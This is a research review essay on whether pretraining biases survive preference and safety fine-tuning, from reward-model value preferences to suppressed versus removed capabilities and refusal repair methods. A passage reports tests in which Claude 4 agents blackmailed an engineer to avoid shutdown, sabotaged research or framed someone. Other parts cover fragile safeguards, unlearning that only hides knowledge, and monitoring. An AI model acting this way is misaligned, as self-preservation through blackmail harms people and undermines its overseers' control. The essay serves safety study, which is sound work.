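A reward model can inherit biases from its base model as well as learn them from preference data. A developer who knows about an inherited bias could subtract it from the scores, as with a bias for length, but few would think to check whether a reward model ranks freedom above love. Christian and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training removes such biases, using reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

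### Scoring every one-word answer

They gave each reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score candidate words as answers. The full method scores every token in the model's vocabulary, so it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. An earlier search of this kind had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

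To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers tried ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They grouped the answers using a dictionary from psychology that covers two broad kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "family").

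As answers to "the best thing", the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. This matters because a model that merely gave high scores to certain words would rank them highly for both questions.

The difference is moderate, and communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

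A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Words about authority ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words about loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones, but this was true for both the best and the worst thing. That looks more like a preference for the words than for the values. Only words about care showed the same reversal as agency and communion.

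### The same difference in the base models

The underlying language models differ in the same way. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion nouns as answers, and found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. Ideal reward training makes an answer's new probability p(y) proportional to its old one, p₀(y), times e^(βr(y)), so the reward is

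r(y) = (1/β) · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + a constant

If Gemma is the starting model, r is the reward that would turn it into Llama. But the raw log ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever be likely to produce. A nonsense token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in one model and 10⁻¹² in the other has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word with probabilities of 50% and 1% has a log ratio of only 3.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models.

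On this measure, "Freedom" ranked first among the 85,517 tokens that the two models share, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap mostly grew with size.

### How many preference pairs it takes

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data. They repeated their search every 1,000 training steps.

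On Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and then narrowed. Training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". It raised the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through the two-pass run, after roughly 50,000 pairs, and the rest of the gap remained.

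In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback, those with more data ended with smaller gaps between Llama and Gemma. It took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference, but this figure is only a rough guide because there was one run per setting.

The narrowing also does not carry over to other base models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others did not narrow with training on Skywork data and may have widened. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

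The researchers also examined Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and still found a striking gap. However, that group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. The result shows that a large number of pairs is not always enough, but not how many pairs ordinary training would need.

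The controlled runs used only small models and tested only two kinds of value, so other inherited differences might take more or less data to remove. There is also no correct answer to whether love is greater than freedom, so a closed gap shows only that two reward models agree. Both could have learned the same bias from the preference data.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found persistent differences between base models, though it measured a different trait in chatbots. The researchers asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued being informative and being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, using two algorithms. The estimated values shifted most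 in the first quarter of training, and the choice of dataset affected both models, but Qwen generally stayed more informative than Llama.

In the one exception, one of the algorithms brought a measure of how informative the speaker wants to appear to about the same value for every combination of model and dataset. All the runs with that algorithm used the same reward model, which may explain the agreement.

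### When the later data teach the bias again

Other experiments suggest that the base model's bias has little effect on the fine-tuned model's bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced the bias of the language model RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, then measured the fine-tuned model's bias. In one task, the model predicted people's occupations from online biographies. It recognised surgeons whose biographies originally used "he" 1.3 times as often as those whose biographies used "she", even though the researchers had removed the pronouns.

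Deleting the gender directions from RoBERTa's word embeddings reduced the bias measured before fine-tuning but left this ratio roughly the same. Even subtracting 50 times the usual amount barely changed the pattern of bias across occupations. A network that began fine-tuning with random weights, and so had no bias to inherit, ended up with much the same pattern.

Most of this comes from the biographies used for fine-tuning. Few of the surgeons in them are women, so fine-tuning can teach the stereotype again. Across all the experiments, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct predictions for women to those for men. A large reduction in the bias before fine-tuning was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

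When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation in the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same (correlation 0.94), which suggests that those data were not its only source. Orgad and colleagues had more success with a balanced dataset on a similar task, also with RoBERTa. The two groups measured bias differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

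The base model's contribution is clearer in a second task, detecting toxic comments. Fine-tuned models often flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people. When the researchers removed all fine-tuning comments that mentioned these groups, the old pattern of bias disappeared in a network with random initial weights (correlation 0.09 with the original) but hardly changed in the pretrained model (0.93). The pretrained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. It had probably learned how people use the word from its pretraining text, and the cleaned data contained nothing to correct it.

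### Directions that the new data never touch

Deleting every mention of a group can therefore protect an inherited bias. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a linear classifier. Let w be its weights, x an input and y the correct label, 0 or 1. For the logistic loss, the gradient on one example is

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

Every update is a multiple of some input x. If the third entry of x is zero in all the new data, the third weight never changes, however many examples there are and however long training lasts. More generally, 1,000 examples with 3,000 entries each leave at least 2,000 directions in which the old weights stay exactly as they were. (Many training runs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would slowly erode them.)

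Deep networks do something similar. The researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a classifier on them, and then adapted it to new tasks whose images had no squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused errors. The effect was strongest when they retrained only the last layer, but it remained when they fine-tuned the whole network. Surprisingly, it was no stronger when more of the original images contained the square.

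They then put squares on the new training images at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Fine-tuning the whole network on these images removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. Both methods used the same data, so the difference came from how much of the network could change.

The results were similar for natural features. A classifier trained on images where dogs, but not cats, appeared with people still responded strongly to people after fine-tuning on images without people. Another classifier had learned to associate men with old age and women with youth, and this bias persisted after fine-tuning on images of women only, half of them young and half old. When only the last layer could change, adding images of men with the same age balance did not remove the bias.

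Salman and colleagues also found inherited biases that nobody had planted. An ordinary ImageNet classifier associates yellow circles with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class, the network still reacted to yellow circles, whereas a network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

### Biases that appear only after fine-tuning

Sometimes a base model shows little bias itself but affects which biases it acquires later. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where a model suggests a higher budget if the question first mentions a high number. They finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination.

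One of the biases is a tendency to let the believability of a conclusion affect how the models judge an argument's validity. On one test of this bias, with a scale from −1 to 1, the base models scored close to zero. After ordinary instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most of the models were still biased in the direction typical of their base model.

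Across all the biases, models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. This effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining data may not explain the whole difference. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in public versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike. They suggest intervening in pretraining, since neither instruction dataset overrode the base model's tendencies.

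However, neither dataset was designed to remove the bias. General instruction data may contain very few examples relevant to anchoring, in which case the result is like that of the classifier that was never trained on another yellow square.

### What decides whether a bias persists

Much seems to depend on whether the new data bear on the biased property at all. For a reward model with a linear readout, the gradient of the loss on one preference pair is

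−(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h_A − h_B)

where h_A and h_B are the activations for the preferred and the rejected answer and Δ is the preferred answer's lead in score. If the two answers are equally strong in agency, the pair leaves the readout's weight on agency unchanged. If they differ in agency but people choose between them for unrelated reasons, many such pairs push the weight towards zero. A dataset can therefore be free of a bias and still do nothing to correct it.

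Standard preference data may contain few useful pairs of this kind. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance on political and moral questions and differed mainly in style. Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on example answers changed their stances quickly, while preference training on the standard datasets usually changed them much less. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reported informally that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models also seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning on examples.

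Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. The table shows how much three training algorithms changed the probability of an answer supporting immigration when the supportive answer was the preferred one in the new pairs.

| Algorithm | Standard pairs (UltraFeedback) | Pairs with opposite stances |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
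| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |

The new data had a much stronger effect only with DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs. PPO trains against a reward model and penalises moving away from the starting model, and stances moved further when the researchers weakened that penalty. SimPO stops widening the gap between answers once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin. Relevant data are therefore not enough if the training method keeps the model near its starting point.

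Training away an inherited bias can take few examples if they are relevant. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained an image classifier to recognise gender and then fine-tuned all its weights to recognise other attributes of faces. For 7 of 11 attributes, fine-tuning on 1,024 images made the classifier no more biased than one with less gendered pretraining. The inherited bias stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender in the data.

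Changing which images they used for fine-tuning also helped. In another experiment, they fine-tuned MoCo, a widely used image model pretrained without labels, to recognise bags under the eyes. When women made up 20% of the people with this attribute in the fine-tuning data, the model's false positive rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. Raising women's share to 30%, while keeping the total number of images the same, reduced the difference to 27 points without any loss of accuracy. Raising it to 40% reduced the difference to 5 points, with a small loss of accuracy.

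Fine-tuning on more data can also replace one bias with another. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that image models kept more of their old gender associations after fine-tuning on COCO than on the much larger Open Images, but that fine-tuning on Open Images could introduce new ones.

The remaining factor is how much of the network may change. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation with a rank of 32, so training could alter the output of each adapted weight matrix along at most 32 directions. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* that such limits can preserve a bias. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and a smaller model on harmless replacements for the models' own toxic completions. Fine-tuning all the weights removed most of the toxicity, but fine-tuning at low ranks left most of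 it in place. Accuracy gaps between majority and minority groups were also larger at lower ranks.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) contradicts the finding on groups. Across image and language models of up to 7 billion weights, it found that low-rank training did not consistently worsen differences between groups, and that the rank had little influence. Low rank is unlikely to be the only reason inherited biases persist, since the public Llama 2 and Mistral models that Itzhak and colleagues examined had been fully fine-tuned.

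The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models remained after training on 77,000 pairs, possibly because few of the pairs contrasted achievement with relationships, or because low-rank training could not change enough of the representation. Repeating the runs with all the weights trainable, and separately with pairs that contrast achievement with relationships, would show how much each factor contributed.

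## Safety fine-tuning: suppressed or removed

Preference training only partly closed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and safety fine-tuning may undo much less of what pretraining taught. Language models learn to write scams and insults during pretraining. A model that reliably refuses to write them after safety fine-tuning may have lost the ability, or may still have it but no longer show it.

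### What would count as removal

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a capability in a way that makes it possible to test whether fine-tuning has suppressed or removed it. A model has a capability if a linear readout of at least one layer gives the correct result f(x) for every input x in a stated range. Under this definition, fine-tuning suppresses the capability if some layer still contains f(x) in readable form but later layers turn it into a different output, g(f(x)), where g is called a wrapper. Fine-tuning removes the capability if no layer contains f(x) in readable form any longer.

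The restriction to linear readouts matters because a powerful enough readout could recover the prompt and compute f(x) itself, even if the model had completely lost the ability to do so.

Safety training also targets tendencies, such as making threats to reach a goal. A model can contain detailed knowledge of how blackmail works and never attempt it. Removing a tendency means that the situation no longer triggers the internal computation that used to lead to the act. Suppressing it means that the situation still triggers that computation, but something later in the network overrides it.

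A linear probe can show that information about a task is still present, though not that the model could act on it. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning shows how much the representation has moved, but a small movement can matter a lot and a large one very little. Speed of return is often more informative. Researchers train the model further on ordinary examples of the old task and count the steps until the ability comes back. If it takes n steps, and a comparable model that never had the ability takes n₀, the share of training saved is

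1 − n/n₀

A saving near zero suggests removal, and a saving near one suggests suppression. The comparison model is needed because pretrained models learn many new tasks quickly anyway.

### Counting letters

Jain and colleagues applied these tests to small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting the a's, and then fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. This method gives the correct answer, 5, for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and two b's, where the correct answer is 2.

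When the pretraining data contained very few examples of counting b's, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the models' activations, roughly as well as in the original model. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the models count a's correctly again and worsened their answers on the new task, so fine-tuning had left the old ability intact and added a small wrapper on top.

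The researchers saw the same thing in a transformer they had compiled from a written program, so they knew exactly how it counted. After they fine-tuned it at a low learning rate to count the letter b, it still attended to a.

These results depend on the learning rate. Most of the clear wrappers appeared at a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probes found less of the old ability in models that had learned the shortcut, and pruning a few neurons explained the change less clearly.

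The recovery times are more mixed than the probe results. The ability to count a came back after 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting b, and after about 3,000 steps if it had included very little. The comparison model, which had learned to count b first and had to learn a afterwards, needed about 4,500 steps and reached full accuracy only at the higher learning rate. Recovery therefore took 78–98% fewer steps than learning a for the first time when there had been plenty of practice with b, but only about a third fewer when there had been very little, which is the case with the wrapper.

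In a more realistic test, the researchers trained small language models on children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned the models to write stories without twists, and later trained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never seen a twist in pretraining, so it is a small example of filtering the pretraining data. The table gives the share of stories with a twist at the higher of two learning rates.

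| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on filtered stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned on filtered stories, with randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone hardly suppressed the twists. With randomisation, the fine-tuned model wrote them as rarely as the comparison model did, so testing their behaviour could not have distinguished them. They did differ after thirty steps of retraining, but the evidence is thin, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. The training loss is a more reliable measure. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

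### Why training tends to stop at suppression

The training loss explains much of this. As in preference training, the gradient shrinks as the model gets its examples right. For the next word of a refusal, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. Once the model refuses reliably, the training examples barely change it further, regardless of what remains in the earlier layers. The unused grammar rules in Luo and colleagues' experiment survived for the same reason.

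The gradient is also uneven within an answer. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, and that this shallowness helps explain why safeguards are fragile. This is probably because a refusal becomes predictable after its opening words. Even a model without safety training can continue an apology that has already begun, so the loss on the later words is low from the start and training on them changes the model little.

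Removal may still be possible. A larger learning rate changed more of the representation in the letter-counting models and helped Lubana and colleagues break their classifier's reliance on the box. But removal requires more than a low loss on refusals, which a wrapper alone can achieve.

### Evidence from larger models

Developers sometimes want suppression rather than removal. A model that explains drug interactions to a nurse but refuses to explain them to someone planning a poisoning needs the knowledge in both cases. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how this suppression works in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from Anthropic's interpretability team. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but when a sentence before the question stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

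The team traced the drop to internal features that respond to harm, which interact with a refusal feature to reduce the model's attention to the correct option. Interventions on this mechanism confirmed that the model still had the knowledge. In the definition's terms, an answer available in earlier layers never reached later ones.

Deliberate unlearning is a harder test because its purpose is to remove knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods appear to have hidden the facts rather than removed them. They also compared each neuron in another set of fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with what Jain and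 colleagues saw in models thousands of times smaller than current ones.

Simply comparing activations gives a less clear answer. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. In a late layer, the activations before and after this training had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. But when Chopra passed both sets through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between the two sets of feature strengths was only 0.71.

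Either number could mislead. A cosine similarity of 0.98 doesn't show that little has changed, because activations often share a large component that hardly varies between inputs, and this component can dominate the cosine. Suppose the shared component has length 10 and the part specific to an input has length 2. If fine-tuning replaced the specific part with one of the same length at right angles to it, the activations would change from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2), and their cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96.

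The autoencoder, however, may exaggerate the change. Its features switch on at a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can turn one off completely. It was also not trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. Refusal training moved the features no more than training on school maths did (0.71 for both), and less than training on a language-inference task did (0.56).

Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other kinds, disrupts early layers more than late ones, with 30 affected features against 10. These counts are not very informative, because the analysis lists the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change. It found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer, which gives 30 and 10.

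### When safety behaviour is what gets suppressed

If fine-tuning mostly adds wrappers, later fine-tuning should be able to cover up safety behaviour as well, and developers should be able to recover that behaviour with little further training. Models do often become less safe when someone trains them further for a specialised purpose, even a harmless one.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied models with extra training in long chains of reasoning. Four such models gave harmful answers to 23–45% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered the rate for two of them, so some of the safety behaviour had survived. The reminder also lowered their accuracy at maths by 5 to 13 points.

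The researchers suspected that the models' reasoning mechanisms were suppressing their safety mechanisms. To test this, they deleted neurons that mattered a lot for reasoning problems but not for refusals. The models became much safer. Deleting a random 20% of neurons had no such effect.

A model without its reasoning neurons is of little use on its own, so SafeReAct uses the pruned model as a training target. It trains low-rank adapters in about every fifth layer of the original model. On harmful prompts, the adapters learn to move the activations towards those of the pruned model, which is also given a written safety reminder. On reasoning problems, they learn to keep the activations close to those of the unpruned model. The training takes 300 steps on one GPU and needs no written refusals. The table compares SafeReAct with SafeChain, which fine-tunes on more than 50,000 harmful prompts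 with safe answers and costs over ten times as much.

| Model | Harmful answers: original, SafeReAct, SafeChain | School maths accuracy: original, SafeReAct, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33%, 0%, 27% | 88%, 87%, 63% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45%, 1%, 8% | 92%, 91%, 71% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43%, 0%, 9% | 93%, 91%, 79% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23%, 0%, 7% | 94%, 94%, 81% |

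The near-zero rates are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers used results on JailbreakBench itself to choose how many neurons to delete, and data built from AdvBench, another of their safety tests, to decide which neurons to keep. On a third test, XSTest, harmful answers fell from 8–27% to 2–5%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at 4% or below in the models they checked.

A successful repair that needs few resources and takes its target from the model's own activations is good evidence that the model already contained most of what it needed. It is less certain that this was surviving safety training in the R1 models because, according to the paper, their developers had not started from safety-trained models. Their hidden caution may come from pretraining or from the reasoning data. The evidence that safety training survived is clearer for OpenThinker, which descends from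 a safety-trained version of Qwen, and for a finance model built on a safety-trained Llama, in which SafeReAct cut harmful answers from 47% to 3%.

Han and Takahashi edited model weights without any training. They computed a safety direction from the activations of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights, turned it into a small change to the weights, and added that change to eight related public models. These models had scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruction-tuned one. The change raised their scores by about 8.5 points, with little effect on general ability or on refusals of harmless requests.

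A direction from one model can work in another only if the second model's later layers still respond to it in much the same way, so the patch's success supports the idea that the safety directions survive fine-tuning. But the patch raised safety by more than fine-tuning had lowered it, so it did more than restore what was lost. One of the eight models was also the plain pretrained model, which had no safety training to lose. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. On a family of Qwen models, the average safety score had not fallen, and the patch involved sharper trade-offs with unnecessary refusals and general ability. Han and Takahashi also cite conflicting earlier results on whether refusal directions stay stable under fine-tuning.

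*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The company prepares one low-rank patch for each base model by alternating between two kinds of update. The first trains the model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. The second trains only the patch, to restore refusals while keeping the ordinary answers. The patch therefore has to work on a model that keeps becoming less safe. Afterwards the company adds the patch to each customer's model in about half a second.

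In models fine-tuned on harmful data, sometimes mixed with ordinary tasks, the share of safe answers rose from 1–20% to 94–100%. Accuracy on dialogue summaries, database queries and maths stayed within 1.7 points.

Despite the higher numbers, this is weaker evidence than SafeReAct's results that the original safety training survives. The patch is trained on thousands of examples, including refusals, so it could have taught the models to refuse from scratch. The researchers note that a low-rank change is enough even after a customer has retrained all the weights, and they take this as a sign that safety depends on a few critical directions. They may be right, but a newly learned wrapper could also be low-rank.

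### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons, and for better ones

How far safety training generalises is a separate question from whether it removes anything. A wrapper that responds only to a familiar kind of request will fail on other kinds, but one that responds to harm in general may work almost everywhere, even if the old ability remains intact underneath.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a serious failure of this sort. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acted as agents with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They sometimes used the unethical option, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

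The team considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character and left the older expectations in place for other AI characters.

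As a remedy, the team generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. They then varied the training data. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
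| Dilemmas like the test, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI does the right thing in every one of these dilemmas, with or without the reasoning. The large difference between 15% and 3% comes from the explanation that goes with the act. (This means the explanation in the answer itself. The team had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.)

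The conversations in the last row are odder because the AI has no dilemma of its own and no tools. It only advises a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act), the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the starting point.

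On the original test, the advice data and the largest set of test-like dilemmas did equally well. A separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations, told them apart. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the small advice dataset gave the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues point out the danger in this. Training on cases like the test can make the test useless as a warning and leave the underlying problem almost untouched. They see signs of it in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on such dilemmas but misbehaved in distant situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. (The two models differ in other ways as well.)

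The identification problem plausibly explains this result too. If all the examples resemble each other, a model can fit them by recognising a staged temptation and declining, and nothing in the data favours a more general rule. Adding an explanation to each example adds many tokens that the narrow rule does not predict, so training keeps changing the model after it has learned which action to choose. The team similarly suggests that the advice data teach ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, but did not examine the models' internals to check.

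They also tried to change the older expectations directly by training a base model, before the chat training, on documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of this material was aimed at the test, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used only tasks meant to reduce harm, so it was a mild test of whether the benefit lasts.

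Even this training didn't completely replace the old expectations. Afterward, a model could still answer differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, and the difference remained in Opus 4.5. The training seems to have added a new character that the model can express very reliably, alongside others it still contains.

Fine-tuning can therefore have quite different effects. All these experiments use the same algorithm, and in the dilemma experiment the chosen actions are also the same. The results range from a wrapper of a dozen neurons to a change that carries over from giving advice to acting with tools. They depend on the data, the learning rate and how much of the old representation already fits the new task.

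Training on measured failures can also generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out some narrower fixes. However, these results come from the best of many attempts and cover only problems that researchers already know how to measure.

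Anthropic's later experience is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also says it is getting harder to judge such training by what a model does and writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so a failed override or a surviving tendency may leave fewer traces in the text. The interpretability team now prioritises monitoring the model's activations.

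## Correcting during training compared with correcting afterwards

Rajamanoharan and colleagues could compare early and late correction fairly directly because a sparse autoencoder takes little enough compute to train twice, once normally and once with the gated design. Pretraining a language model twice takes far more compute, and few groups have done it. A fair comparison would give two models the same text, corrective data and amount of compute, test them in the same way, and vary only the timing of the correction. Most published comparisons miss at least one of these conditions, usually because the early model gets more corrective data.

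### Preferences from the start of pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a fair comparison. The researchers trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to stop them from producing toxic text, personal information or Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Automatic scorers (a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal details and a style checker) supplied the preferences by rating every sentence or line of the training data.

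Conditional training was the best method overall. It puts a marker in front of each sentence, "good" if the sentence's score passes a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't, and then trains the model to predict the text as usual. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" marker. The model still learns from the bad sentences, but as text that follows a "bad" marker. The trained model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

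For the late correction, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary training runs that were 50% or 90% complete and used the preference scores only for the remainder. These runs saw the same documents in the same order. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with feedback throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for feedback only in the second half and 0.0023 for feedback only in the last tenth. The model with feedback throughout also resisted attack better, since an automated search for prompts that extract personal details needed ten rounds to be as effective against it as one round was against a fine-tuned model.

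The models had the same size, training text, number of training tokens and tests. But the models corrected late received feedback on only a half or a tenth as many tokens, so the experiment varied the amount of correction along with its timing. A run with feedback only in the first half of training would have helped to separate the two effects. In practice, late correction is usually also brief. Fine-tuning took between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget in the examples the paper cites, well below even the tenth used here. The tests used the same scorers that had labeled the training data, so some of the improvement may be specific to those scorers. The researchers report a significant gap for toxicity and personal information, but not for code style.

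### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 1.7 billion weights, and changed the pretraining text itself. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5. They used another language model to rewrite moderately harmful passages so that they explained the risks, and to turn the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also presented the same moral lessons as educational articles in a separate dataset.

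All the models then went through much the same chat and safety fine-tuning, after which they looked about equally safe. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them once more on school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
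| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Average scores on general benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. Removing the harmful text without replacing it made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Their full system reached 8.4%. Its pretraining also inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful passages. During generation, the system repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations that the marker is most likely to follow, which takes extra computation for every answer.

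These results show that the effects of safety data in pretraining can survive later fine-tuning much better than those of safety fine-tuning alone. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the model trained on unfiltered text never saw the roughly 100 billion tokens of rewritten text at any stage. In a more direct test of timing, a model that saw the warning marker only in fine-tuning answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for a model that had the marker in its pretraining data. But 8% is also the figure for the full system, so the model with the marker in pretraining seems to have had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons as well.

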